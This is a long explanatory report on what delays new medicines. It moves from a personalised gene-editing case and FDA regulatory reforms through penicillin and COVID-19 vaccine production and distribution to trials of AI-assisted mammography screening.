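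The FDA could decide quickly because it was allowing one very ill child to take an experimental drug under a procedure called expanded access, which requires far less evidence than approving a product. The team had also been preparing for such a case since 2023.

AI seems to have played little part, and Doudna's account does not mention it. The DNA around a mutation largely determines which guides could work, so ordinary software can list the candidates and researchers can choose between them with laboratory tests. Better AI might predict unwanted edits more accurately and make some of those tests unnecessary, but someone would still have to make the drug and check it in animals.

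### What one patient cannot show

KJ received a second dose in March and a third in April, and he went home in June. *In Vivo Base Editing for Neonatal Inborn Errors of Metabolism*, a 2026 review, reports that in the seven weeks after the first dose, KJ could eat more protein while taking half as much of his nitrogen-removing medicine, and that he had no serious side effects. In April 2026, Doudna wrote that KJ had recently taken his first steps.

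About half of babies with the disease survive infancy, so KJ's survival alone is weak evidence that the treatment worked. His tolerance of protein is better evidence, especially because he had viral infections during those weeks, and infections often cause a dangerous rise in ammonia. But his doctors judged a liver biopsy too risky, so nobody knows how many of his cells carry the correction. An unwanted edit could cause cancer many years from now.

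One success is also very weak evidence of how often the treatment would work in other children. A treatment that helps only half of patients has an even chance of helping the first one. At the usual 5 percent significance level, a single success rules out only success rates below 5 percent.

### Approving a treatment that changes with each patient

The permission to treat KJ covered no other patient. It did not allow a company to sell the treatment, and few companies could afford a separate approval for every mutation.

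In February 2026 the FDA proposed its "plausible mechanism framework". According to HHS, the US health department, a developer would have to identify the abnormality that causes a disease, show that the treatment acts on it, and confirm in patients that the drug or edit reached its target. Good records of untreated patients would replace a placebo group. For full approval, patients would also have to improve by more than chance could explain, either in their health or in a marker that reliably predicts it. As with stopping a trial early, this works best for diseases that never get better on their own. *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies*, a summary by the law firm McDermott, notes that the legal standard for approval stays the same.

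A second draft, from October 2026, deals with adapting a treatment for another child with a different mutation. *One BLA, Multiple Variants*, from the Michigan trade association MichBio, explains that a developer could define in advance which parts of a treatment may vary, such as the guide RNA. Once the FDA had approved the treatment, a new version within those limits would count as a manufacturing change. The developer could then rely on existing patient data and laboratory tests, where these were good enough, instead of running a new trial. It would still have to check each new combination of guide and editor for unwanted edits.

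This could turn a series of separate drugs into one product that developers adapt to each patient. It would not settle how to design the first trial or who would pay for the treatments.

Neither draft is binding. FDA's *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026) and FDA's *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026) are both labelled "Not for implementation", and the comment period on the second closed on 27 November. The FDA (2026) also began work in October on a broader framework for rare diseases and is still gathering opinions. In FDA's *Delivering Answers and Hope for Rare Disease Families* (2026), the agency's acting head, Kyle Diamantas, counts 28 new drugs for rare diseases approved in a year, but says nearly 95 percent of patients with rare diseases have no approved treatment. Faster approval can help only the patients among them for whom someone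 has developed a treatment.

Holly Fernandez Lynch and Steven Joffe, who study medical ethics and law, support the February framework for treatments that only one or a few people need. In Penn LDI's *Refining FDA’s Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), they worry that it will be applied more widely, because FDA leaders have said they would not limit it to very rare diseases. Researchers can usually recruit enough patients with a common disease for a randomised trial, so there is much less reason to go without one.

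### Faster decisions for selected drugs

Other reforms apply to ordinary drugs. In June 2025 the FDA announced national priority vouchers for selected companies. HHS promises voucher holders a decision within one to two months of a complete application, though reviewers can take longer if they find problems. A decision normally takes 10 to 12 months, according to American Action Forum, a think tank.

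The FDA (2026) decided on one voucher drug, the lung cancer treatment Hernexeos, in 44 days. Tumours had shrunk substantially in 76 percent of previously untreated patients, compared with the 30 to 45 percent that doctors usually expect. The decision was relatively easy because the effect was large and the FDA had already approved the drug in 2025 for patients who had tried other treatments. Companies with vouchers also get more contact with reviewers before they apply, so some of the work happens before the review period begins. In March, *This Week at FDA* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported that people were questioning the agency's claims about the scheme's speed.

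Still, the FDA can review a drug faster when it makes it a priority, as it also did when it authorised COVID-19 vaccines for emergency use in 2020. Saving nine months on every drug would be the reverse of the budget office's example. Each drug would arrive sooner, but the number approved per year would hardly rise. If the FDA has no spare reviewers, though, speeding up selected drugs may delay the others.

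The choice of drugs has also drawn criticism. BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA's New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* describes the selection process as murky. CSPI (2026), a consumer group, found that 10 of the first 22 voucher drugs belonged to companies that had made pricing deals with the White House. That overlap is partly deliberate, since lower prices are an official ground for a voucher, but it makes political favouritism harder to rule out. FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* states that the usual scientific teams still make their own recommendations and that the relevant FDA centre decides.

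### Asking for less evidence

The FDA has traditionally wanted two large trials before approval, although since 1997 US law has let it accept one trial plus supporting evidence. In early 2026 its leaders made one trial the default. They argued that, given advances in biology and trial design, "over-reliance on two trials no longer makes sense" (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

A second trial makes it less likely that a useless drug will appear to help by chance. Under the usual standard, the probability of this is 1 in 40 with one trial and 1 in 1,600 with two. A single trial with a stricter standard could give the same protection, but it would need almost as many patients as two ordinary trials. A second trial can also reveal mistakes that extra patients would not, such as a flaw in how the first was run.

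Dropping the second trial saves more money than time, because companies often run the two side by side. Some drugs that are now too expensive to test might become worth testing. But a trial that starts under the new policy may take years to finish, so there are no useful results yet.

The same is true of animal testing. Congress removed the general legal requirement for animal tests in 2022, and in April 2025 the FDA published a plan to replace many of them with computer models and tests on human cells, starting with antibody drugs. The savings could be large for drugs that act differently in animals than in people. But a company still needs some way to find a safe first dose, and the replacements will take time to validate.

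The FDA has also begun to set standards for evidence produced with AI. In draft guidance from January 2025, it asks companies to state what question a model will help answer, how much depends on the answer, and why the model is reliable enough for that use. A model that helps choose a trial's dose would therefore need stronger support if there were no other evidence for that dose. The guidance does not cover AI used to discover drugs, because companies do not need the FDA's permission to search for molecules. In an essay for the Petrie-Flom Center, Epstein and Niazi support this approach but want the agency to move faster. They also want companies to test such models against real patients' outcomes, because agreement with other models is weak evidence that a model is accurate.

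### Permission or notification

To start an early trial in the United States, a company needs approval from an ethics board and must give the FDA 30 days to object. Teslo explains that most early trials in Australia need approval only from an ethics committee, which also reviews the science. The company then notifies the national regulator, which can inspect or stop the trial.

Teslo reports that trial centres in Australia can start giving drugs to patients about twice as fast, but the figure comes from informal interviews with industry leaders. Insilico first gave rentosertib to people there, in a small study in 2021. Australia also refunds part of smaller companies' research spending, so its popularity with them does not prove that its notification system is better. Comparing how often volunteers come to harm in the two countries would help settle the matter, but Teslo does not do so.

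Skipping the FDA's 30-day review would save only that month. Most of any further saving would have to come from preparing less paperwork and running fewer supporting studies. If a US company takes six months to get from finished animal tests to the first human dose, halving that would save three months. That is small compared with a decade of development, but a team that needed three early trials in a row, each informing the next, would save nine months in total.

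Teslo would keep prior permission for riskier treatments, including new gene therapies. KJ's doctors would therefore still have had to ask.

### Reading, evidence and caution

Regulation takes time in three ways: officials read applications, they demand evidence, and companies do more than the rules require because they fear rejection. Sertkaya and Berger's averages, which give 117 months from synthesis to approval, allow a rough comparison.

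Regulators spend at most 17 months reviewing applications, or 15 percent of the total development time. This includes the 30 days before the first trial and the 16 months of final review, part of which companies spend answering questions. If review were instant, development would still take 8.3 years.

About 70 months, or 60 percent of the total, pass between the start of Phase 1 and the application for approval. Most of that time is spent producing evidence. Safety tests that the FDA requires also take up some of the 30 months before Phase 1, though the chemistry would take time under any rules.

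The effect of caution is harder to measure because it is included in the other periods. A company planning a five-year trial has to guess what the FDA will accept at the end, and it may add patients or an extra study to be safe. Frequent policy changes could make this worse, even when each one relaxes the rules. Clear agreements help, like the one that let Entera plan its trial around bone density. Even if caution accounted for a quarter of the 70 months, that would be only about 17 months, the same as the reading.

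The demand for evidence is therefore probably by far the largest of the three. But removing it would not save all of that time, because doctors and insurers also want to know whether a drug works and might insist on a trial anyway.

### What the demand for evidence prevents

Before 1962, companies could sell a drug in the United States without proving that it worked. Congress then required that proof, and the FDA reviewed the drugs it had allowed onto the market since 1938. By 1984 it had judged about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective. Doctors had prescribed many of them for years, which suggests that ordinary medical experience is a poor way to find out that a drug is useless.

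It can also miss serious harm. People who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, many doctors gave such patients encainide or flecainide, which suppress irregular heartbeats. The US government then paid for a trial in patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had suppressed. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. A doctor could hardly have noticed the extra deaths without a comparison group, because some patients die after a heart attack whatever they take.

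The FDA had already approved both drugs for other heart rhythm problems, so its rules did not prevent this harm. But the case shows why a sensible theory and a good early measurement may not be enough. A large trial before approval did keep odanacatib, an osteoporosis drug that raised the risk of stroke, from harming more patients.

A six-year-old girl in China died in 2025 after receiving an experimental gene-editing treatment for a rare genetic condition. *Researcher Faces Investigation for Concealing 6-Year-Old Girl’s Death in Gene-Editing Trial* (Cara, 2026) reports that the treatment probably killed her, that her family had reportedly paid more than $800,000 towards the trial, and that the lead researcher did not make the death public. His university began investigating only in July 2026, after journalists revealed it. *Girl’s undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags*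 (McCarthy, 2026) discusses the case in the context of the Chinese industry's rapid growth. Other researchers could not learn from a death they did not know about, so treatments made for one person need public reporting at least as much as ordinary drugs do.

Delay also harms patients, but less visibly than a bad drug does, because it's impossible to identify the people who would have lived if a good drug had arrived sooner. This gives regulators a reason to be too careful. For children with worsening, fatal diseases, waiting may be the greater risk, and doctors have long debated how to weigh that risk against safety, according to Cara (2026), in *After 2 Deaths and Reports of Brain Tumors*.

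Whether skipping a Phase 3 trial does more good than harm depends partly on how quickly doctors would notice that a drug does not work or does harm. Suppose a drug has a 65.5 percent chance of passing the trial, the trial would delay it by three years, and it would save 1,000 lives a year if it works. Avoiding the delay would save 1,965 lives on average. Suppose also that a drug that would have failed the trial leads to 500 extra deaths a year, because it does harm or replaces something better. With a 34.5 percent chance of failure, the average loss is about 170 lives for each year that doctors keep using the drug. Skipping the trial would therefore do more harm than good if doctors took more than about 11 years to notice the problem. The chance of a drug working would probably fall over time, because companies that did not have to prove their drugs worked would have less reason to drop the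 weak ones.

The balance also depends on how much researchers already know. Epstein and Niazi argue that each piece of evidence regulators require should address a specific uncertainty. For a biosimilar, a near copy of an existing biological medicine, laboratory comparisons can sometimes show so much that another trial of its benefits would add little. The same may one day be true of a new guide RNA for a proven gene editor. But a drug that treats Alzheimer's disease in a way nobody has tried in people would need a full trial, even if an AI model predicted with high confidence that it would work. Regulators could therefore safely shorten much of the wait if AI mostly produces new versions of proven treatments, but much less of it for drugs that work in entirely new ways.

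## Penicillin and COVID-19 vaccines: making and distributing enough

KJ Muldoon's doctors needed only three doses of his drug, but a medicine for a common disease has to reach millions of people. When researchers first show that such a medicine works, there may be no factory that can make it. Penicillin, the first true antibiotic, took more than 16 years to get from a laboratory dish to ordinary pharmacies. The first COVID-19 vaccines took less than a year to go from design to public use, but a year after that, fewer than 1 in 25 people in the poorest countries had received a full course.

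### Ten years without a drug

In September 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist in London, noticed that no bacteria were growing around a mould on one of his dishes. The American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin* reports that his assistants could not isolate penicillin, the active substance, because it broke down easily, and that the biochemist Harold Raistrick also tried and failed. Fleming's 1929 paper mentioned medical uses only in passing.

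Nobody made progress on purifying penicillin for a decade, according to *The Discovery of Penicillin* (Gaynes, 2017). By the early 1930s most researchers had lost interest in drugs against bacteria. Their interest returned after the sulfa drugs, which came from the dye industry, cured some infections. Ernst Chain then found Fleming's old paper and suggested to Howard Florey, the head of his Oxford laboratory, that they try again.

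The Oxford team began serious work on penicillin in 1939. They extracted the penicillin from the mould's broth into a solvent, then back into water, and removed impurities with a recently invented technique. In 1940 they showed that it protected mice from deadly bacteria. In February 1941 they gave it to Albert Alexander, a policeman with a severe infection. He improved within days, but the supply ran out and he died.

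Manufacturing therefore explains only part of the delay. About eleven years passed before the Oxford team began its work, and only four between Alexander's treatment and general sale in the United States. AI models can now notice a neglected paper and propose a way to follow it up, so better AI might have shortened the eleven-year wait more than any other part of penicillin's history.

### From bedpans to tanks

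The Oxford team grew the mould on the surface of a liquid, in baths, bedpans, milk churns and food tins. They needed up to 500 litres of broth a week just for animal experiments and the first patients. British companies were too busy with the war to take over production, so in the summer of 1941 Florey and his colleague Norman Heatley went to the United States. Their most useful contact was a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, that specialised in fermentation.

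Researchers there first improved the broth by adding corn-steep liquor, a by-product of making cornstarch, which raised the yield tenfold. They also wanted to grow the mould throughout a large, stirred tank with air bubbling through it, a method called deep-tank fermentation. Florey's strain made hardly any penicillin that way, so the laboratory tested moulds from around the world. Gaynes reports that the best one came from a cantaloupe at a Peoria fruit market and made six times as much penicillin as Fleming's strain. Other laboratories then used X-rays and ultraviolet light to create mutants that made even more.

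Companies still had to make the process work on an industrial scale. Aerating the broth made it foam, the tanks needed new cooling and mixing systems, and purification could destroy two-thirds of the penicillin. At the end of 1942, the United States had enough penicillin to treat fewer than 100 patients.

During the war, the US government removed much of the financial risk of making penicillin. In 1943 the War Production Board considered more than 175 companies, chose 21 and gave them priority for building materials. Sampat (2022), in *Second World War and the direction of medical innovation*, explains that the government built some of the plants itself. Companies built others because they knew the military would buy the drug at a price that covered their costs plus a profit. Without that assurance, they had good reason to hesitate, because their fermentation tanks would have become worthless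 if chemists had found a cheap way to make penicillin without mould. Government research leaders thought this synthetic method was more likely to work and put more money into it, but it did not succeed during the war.

The table shows US penicillin output. The last column assumes that treating severe blood poisoning takes a million units, the figure given in Time's wartime news report *Penicillin Production*.

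| Year | Output (billion units) | Equivalent number of severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1943 | 21 | 21,000 |
| 1944 | 1,663 | 1.7 million |
| 1945 | 6,800 | 6.8 million |
| 1949 | 133,229 | 133 million |

Over the same six years the price of a million units fell from $200 to less than $1.

Most of this growth came from increased capacity, and little came from faster production. Time reports that growing the mould in tanks took three days instead of six, which would at most double the annual output of a given volume of broth. But a 10,000-gallon tank holds as much as nearly 38,000 of the one-litre flasks companies started with, and the new strains made far more penicillin per litre.

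While production capacity for penicillin was short, the military had priority, and a Boston doctor, Chester Keefer, rationed the rest to civilians for whom other treatments had failed. The government lifted all restrictions on 15 March 1945.

Albert Elder, who coordinated the penicillin production programme, recalled that companies had held information back and that sharing it freely would have sped up the work, Sampat reports. A biographical article, *Alexander Fleming*, instead credits an unprecedented free exchange of technical information. AI could probably have helped with the search through ingredients and strains, which resembles GPT-5's search for a cheaper protein recipe at Ginkgo, but it could not have supplied the tanks or persuaded competitors to share their methods.

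### Moderna's 340 days

In January 2020, Chinese researchers published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus. Within days, the American company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on a vaccine design. The vaccine consists of RNA in tiny droplets of fat, much like those that later carried KJ's gene editor. Cells use the RNA to make the spike protein found on the virus's surface, which the immune system then learns to recognise.

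| Step | Date in 2020 | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Moderna and the NIH settle the sequence | 13 January | – |
| First volunteer receives a dose | 16 March | 63 |
| Phase 3 begins, with about 30,000 people | 27 July | 133 |
| The FDA authorises emergency use | 18 December | 144 |

Even if the design had taken no time, the vaccine would have arrived only a few days sooner. The design was quick because researchers had spent years on RNA vaccines and related coronaviruses, and already knew which protein to use and how to hold it in the right shape. *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year* (Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues, 2026) excludes the cost of this earlier research because funders had already paid for it. Counting only from January 2020 makes the effort look faster and cheaper than it was.

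Moderna saved more time by overlapping the phases. It began Phase 2 in May, while researchers were still following the Phase 1 volunteers, and began Phase 3 in July.

Phase 3 went quickly because the virus was spreading fast and the vaccine worked very well. By the end of November, 196 volunteers had fallen ill with COVID-19, 185 of them on placebo and 11 on the vaccine. By the formula for fracture trials, a trial of a product that prevents 90 percent of cases needs only about 8 cases to prove that it works. The trial would still have had about 20 cases in the same period with a tenth of the infections, but only two with a hundredth, and reaching eight would then have taken more than a year.

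About three months of the wait were fixed, whatever the infection rate. Volunteers received their second dose 28 days after the first, and the FDA wanted at least half of them to have two months of follow-up after that.

Meanwhile, companies were building factories and making doses that they would have had to throw away if the trials had failed. Governments carried much of this risk. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that developing all the COVID-19 vaccines and delivering them for a year cost $79.4 billion. More than half of that, $42.7 billion, went to advance purchases, which governments agree to before anyone knows whether a vaccine works. Companies invested $14.1 billion, and public and nonprofit funders invested another $13.2 billion. Delivery cost about $8.9 billion. That figure is probably too low, because it uses a per-person cost from lower-income countries, $3.70, for the whole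 world.

### What an ordinary drug could copy

Any company can overlap its trials, but for most drugs this would waste a lot of money. According to Sertkaya and Berger, only 35.9 percent of drugs pass Phase 2. A company that started Phase 3 at the same time as Phase 2 would reach the market up to 27 months sooner, but it would start 2.8 Phase 3 trials for every one it runs now. It could stop the failing trials early, but by then many more patients would have taken a drug that doesn't work.

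If better predictions from AI doubled the Phase 2 success rate, the company would start only 1.4 large trials for each one worth running. That would make it cheaper to run the trials side by side, which shortens the total time, although Teslo is right that knowing a drug will work does not make its trial any shorter.

A company can also build factories before it has Phase 3 results. With a 65.5 percent chance of passing Phase 3, a company that always did this would build about three plants for every two it needed. That could be worthwhile for a drug that needs a new kind of plant and has many patients waiting. It wouldn't help with most tablets, because existing factories can make them.

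Earlier research helps most when a new product closely resembles an old one. A vaccine against a new variant of a virus can reuse the earlier vaccine's droplets, factories and safety data, much as a new gene-editing treatment can pair a proven editor with a new guide RNA.

Public money on this scale is harder to copy, because governments spent it to end an emergency. Gross and Sampat (2021), in *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*, cite an estimate that the pandemic would cost the United States $16 trillion through 2021, about 90 percent of a year's national output. That made it easy to decide to pay for factories that might never open. The American atomic bomb project used the same reasoning when it planned pilot plants for five ways of making bomb material at once, two of which had failed by early 1943. Few single drugs are worth nearly that much, though a government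 could still buy some, such as a new antibiotic, in advance.

For most drugs, researchers cannot reproduce the high infection rate that sped up the COVID-19 vaccine trials. They can test a vaccine where a disease is common, or deliberately infect volunteers if doctors have a reliable treatment, but they cannot make strokes or fractures happen sooner. Regulators, hospitals and volunteers also cannot give every drug priority. In 2020 they put COVID-19 first, and trials of other drugs had to wait.

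### Who received the first doses

The governments first in line for vaccines had bought doses in advance, and most of them were rich. Benjamin and colleagues report the vaccines' benefits per vaccinated person and for whole populations. Comparing the two gives the share of people who had received a full course by 8 December 2021. The figures exclude China.

| Countries, by income | Fully vaccinated |
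|---|---|
| High | 69% |
| Upper-middle | 50% |
| Lower-middle | 30% |
| Low | 3.6% |

For most of 2021, the world's factories could not make enough COVID-19 vaccine for everyone. In 2022 they could, but by the end of that year only about a quarter of people in low-income countries had received a dose, compared with more than three-quarters in rich ones. By then the bottleneck had moved from making vaccines to giving them. Clinics needed freezers, staff and transport, some donated doses arrived close to their expiry date, and many people no longer saw the point of a vaccine against a disease they had already had. Hospitals have also taken up AI tools unevenly, even though software can be copied without a factory.

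Coverage was low even though vaccination was a good investment for poor countries. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that vaccinating one person in a low-income country saved about $20 in lost work and hospital care, far more than the $3.70 that delivery cost. The $3.70 excludes the price of the doses, which donors could have paid.

### How many deaths the vaccines prevented

The best-known estimates of deaths prevented by COVID-19 vaccines come from *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson and colleagues, 2022), which simulated the epidemic in 185 countries and territories with and without vaccines. Based on officially reported deaths, it estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million of the 18.1 million deaths that would otherwise have occurred by December 2021. Because many countries missed a large share of their COVID-19 deaths, it also made an estimate based on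 excess deaths, meaning all deaths above the normal number. That estimate was about 20 million deaths prevented.

Using actual death rates in 141 countries, economists at the University of Southern California and Brown University found in a working paper that vaccination had prevented 2.4 million deaths by August 2021, according to CIDRAP's *Global COVID vaccination saved 2.4 million lives in first 8 months*. This result contradicts the larger figures less than it seems to, because it covers a shorter period, when much of the world was still waiting for vaccines.

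John Ioannidis and colleagues' July 2025 estimate is harder to reconcile with them. EATG's *New study shows millions saved by COVID vaccination* gives their figure as 2.5 million deaths prevented, and their range is 1.4 to 4 million. That is about a sixth of Watson and colleagues' lower figure, although it covers almost four years instead of one. It equals one death prevented for every 5,400 doses, and about 90 percent of the people saved were 60 or older, HealthDay reports.

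Part of the gap comes from different assumptions about the virus and the vaccines. According to an explanation reported by EATG, researchers in 2021 overestimated how well the vaccines worked, underestimated how quickly protection faded and had poorer estimates of how often an infection was fatal. A model multiplies these three factors together, so if each true value were 40 percent lower than assumed, the number of deaths prevented would be about a fifth of the estimate.

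The estimate of lives saved by vaccines is also uncertain because Watson and colleagues simulated a world without vaccines but kept people's behaviour and government restrictions as they actually were. Without vaccines, many people would probably have stayed at home for longer, which would have prevented some of the deaths. This makes the estimate too high, although it also leaves out the benefit of being able to go out again.

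Nobody can observe what would have happened without the vaccines, so the disagreement may never be settled, but the investment looks good on any of these figures. Benjamin and colleagues used the model based on excess deaths and found that the vaccines returned at least $60 for each dollar spent. Dividing their benefits by eight, to match 2.5 million deaths averted instead of 20 million, would still give a return of more than $7 per dollar.

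Estimates of how many deaths fairer distribution would have prevented are closer together. CIDRAP's *COVID-19 vaccines saved an estimated 20 million lives in 1 year* reports that Watson and colleagues estimated 599,300 deaths would have been prevented by meeting the World Health Organization's target of 40 percent coverage in every country by the end of 2021. The economists' working paper estimates that equal distribution would have prevented another 670,000 by August. The figures are close partly by coincidence, because the two papers considered different changes over different periods. If infections were less deadly than these researchers assumed, both figures are also too high.

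The largest gain from scarce doses would have come from vaccinating old people in poor countries before healthy young adults in rich ones. Equal coverage across countries would have been less effective, because an average dose prevented fewer deaths in poor countries, whose populations are younger.

### The argument that the whole economy is too small

Both cases suggest that limited industrial capacity can delay medical progress as much as limited research can. In *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) go much further, arguing that the main barrier to better health is the size of the world economy. They think extending lives beyond 120 years will require technologies such as machines that repair cells molecule by molecule. Even with excellent medical research, these technologies would depend on materials and precision factories that do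 not exist.

Their best example is the MRI scanner, which uses a powerful magnet and radio signals to make images of the inside of the body. Medical research alone could not have produced one in 1925. Its magnet needs liquid helium, which was not reliably available until the middle of the century. The scanner also needs sensitive radio electronics, which were poorly developed before the 1940s, and computers that became affordable only in the 1970s. Engineers developed most of this technology for other purposes, just as the food industry developed the refrigeration that vaccines now depend on.

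Barnett and colleagues conclude that AI will help medicine most by doing every kind of work, including construction, administration and quality control. They consider current models too unreliable for this and want more capable ones. If they are right, frontier AI development matters to patients even where medical AI achieves little. They have a commercial interest in this conclusion because their company, Mechanize, builds training environments for AI that automates software engineering. Their essay ends by inviting engineers to apply for jobs.

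The United States had the fermentation industry that penicillin needed. *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History* describes how Pfizer had used mould to make citric acid for food and drink since 1919. Corn-steep liquor was plentiful because American factories made so much cornstarch. Britain had discovered the drug but was short of workers and raw materials. At one point in the war, the Minister of Supply told the UK Parliament that seven British plants were making penicillin, six of them only pilot plants. In occupied France, researchers made enough for about 30 patients during the whole war.

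The American economy did not have to become much larger before penicillin could be mass-produced. American industry had already been making citric acid from mould for nine years when Fleming discovered penicillin, and another decade passed before anyone purified the drug. Once production took off, output rose almost 80-fold in a year, far faster than any economy grows. The war had made materials scarcer. Pfizer put its tanks in an old ice factory and searched the surrounding states for second-hand boilers, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Pfizer's Penicillin Pioneers*. The plant opened in March 1944 with 14 tanks of 9,000 gallons each, as National Geographic's *How World War II put penicillin into every pharmacy* reports. The government had made penicillin a priority and moved existing resources towards it.

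The COVID-19 vaccines fit the argument even less well. Their $79.4 billion cost was about 0.1 percent of a year's output in the countries that Benjamin and colleagues studied. The world was rich enough to vaccinate everyone, but there were too few of the right factories in early 2021, and the first doses went to the countries that had paid for them. Poor countries, however, were held back by the size of their economies. The same sum would have been 18 percent of the yearly output of the study's low-income countries combined, so they could not have outbid rich ones. Growth in those countries would have helped their people more than global growth would have.

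Penicillin and the vaccines needed only modest extensions of existing industries, so neither case tests Barnett and colleagues' claim about radically new treatments. They may well be right about a future treatment that needs something as unfamiliar as liquid helium was in 1925. They are much less convincing about the drugs in trials today, most of which ordinary factories can make. A larger economy could pay for more trial centres, but each patient in rentosertib's trial would still have to spend a year on the drug or the placebo.

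## AI reading of mammograms: from trial evidence to uneven use

A company can copy software that reads mammograms (X-rays of the breast) to any hospital in minutes. So if a screening programme still doesn't use it years after a successful trial, the cause must lie in adoption.

In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram because each misses some cancers. Zhang (2026) reports in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* that fewer than 1 in 100 scans in the UK show signs of cancer. Radiologists therefore spend most of their reading time on scans of healthy women, even though many countries are short of radiologists.

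### The Swedish trial

The best evidence comes from a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to screening with or without AI (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*). Without AI, two radiologists read each scan. With AI, a program called Transpara first gave each scan a risk score. One radiologist then read the scans with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). The program also pointed out suspicious areas to the radiologists, but people made every decision.

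The counts below come from ecancer, a news site for cancer specialists.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed in the next two years | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Screening with AI found 29 percent more cancers with almost no increase in false alarms. Cancers that appear between screenings, called interval cancers, matter more to patients because they are often aggressive. Their rate was 12 percent lower with AI, but the margin of error runs from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20 percent higher, and they succeeded. By the formula for fracture trials, proving a 12 percent reduction would require a far larger trial, with about 2,600 interval cancers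 among about 1.6 million women.

The table also shows that AI led to 76 more cancers being found at screening but only 11 fewer afterwards, so most of the extra ones would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have kept growing, and finding them early may save lives, but others might never have harmed the women, who would then have been treated unnecessarily. Both kinds raise the share of cancers found at screening. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, so detection is a surrogate here, much as bone density is for fractures.

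The saving in work is much clearer. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports a 44 percent reduction in reading, from an early analysis in 2023. This implies nearly nine in ten scans needed only one radiologist.

### How long the evidence took

| Event | Date | Years since the trial began |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish trial enrols its first women | April 2021 | – |
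| Copenhagen region starts routine use | November 2021 | 0.6 |
| Swedish trial enrols its last women | December 2022 | 1.7 |
| First results, on safety and workload | August 2023 | 2.3 |
| Full results on cancers found | February 2025 | 3.8 |
| Results on interval cancers | January 2026 | 4.8 |
| UK trial begins | November 2026 | 5.6 |

The trial took 57 months from enrolling the first woman to publishing the last result. Recruitment took 20 months, the two-year follow-up took 24, and data collection, analysis and publication took the other 13. Only the follow-up had a fixed length, because interval cancers need time to appear.

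By then the software was old. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact in Reducing* (Hall, 2026) reports that the trial used version 1.7.0 of Transpara, whereas Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists version 2.1.0 among products the FDA cleared in 2024. Trials of AI-designed drugs have the same problem, but with software, researchers can get around part of it by running a new version on stored scans from women whose later health is known. This takes days instead of years, but it cannot show how radiologists will react to the new version's scores.

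Copenhagen relied on stored scans from the beginning. *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening in Capital Region* (Vejborg, 2026) describes two simulations based on the past scans of 114,421 women. The region then introduced AI almost two years before results from any randomised trial were available. A radiologist still looked at every scan, which limited the risk.

### Who uses it now

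Denmark remains ahead of most countries. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI transforms landscape in breast radiology* reports that two of Denmark's four other regions are preparing to follow Copenhagen, and that Australia and Iceland have chosen their suppliers. In Sweden, Sjödin (2025) listed at least six regions that planned to introduce AI, including Skåne, where the trial's lead researchers work. The regions didn't wait for national guidance; according to AI Sweden, the country's health board was still running a preliminary study on AI in screening, due to end in April 2026.

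Norway is running its own trial. By December 2025 it had recruited about 57,000 of the 140,000 women needed, and the organisers hoped to reach the full number in 2026 (FHI, Norway's public health institute, 2025).

The UK trial, EDITH, is the largest and has been slow to start. The Department of Health and Social Care's *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* (2025) announced it in February 2025, and the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* gave April as the starting date. The ethics committee approved the trial in November 2025, and it began in Cambridgeshire a year later, 21 months after the announcement. The Swedish researchers took slightly less time to recruit all their women.

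The EDITH trial will compare ordinary double reading with two uses of AI, replacing the second reader and sorting the scans as in Sweden, according to its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast* (2025). About 660,000 women will take part at some 30 centres. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that this will take three years, so a national decision before 2030 looks unlikely. Counting interval cancers will take up to three years longer.

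If AI worked as well in the UK as in Sweden, it would find about 3,000 more cancers a year among the 2.1 million women screened. This is a rough measure of the harm from delaying its use, but it is too high because some of those cancers would never have caused harm and radiologists would find others in time at the next screening.

### What holds the others back

One reason to repeat the trial is that its results may not transfer to the UK, which screens women every three years, less often than Sweden. UK hospitals also use various scanners and will test several AI products. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested an AI system on scans from 115,973 women in five screening services. The system found 9.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.5 for the first radiologist, and it performed well in all five services. But it would have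 called back 65 women per 1,000 for more tests, compared with 55 for the first radiologist. EDITH's limit is 2 extra per 1,000. Radiologists will overrule some of the AI's suggestions, so the real increase should be smaller, but that is hard to know without a trial.

Payment is a bigger obstacle in the United States. DenseBreast-info, an information site for patients and doctors, notes that AI adds costs for clinics and that insurers do not pay for it separately. A European health service that employs two radiologists to read each scan can recover the cost of the software from the work it saves, but American clinics usually employ only one reader per scan, so there is no second reading for AI to replace. AJMC's *AI in Breast Cancer Care Outpaces Coverage and Guidelines* (2026) found that insurance rules still lagged behind the technology in July 2026.

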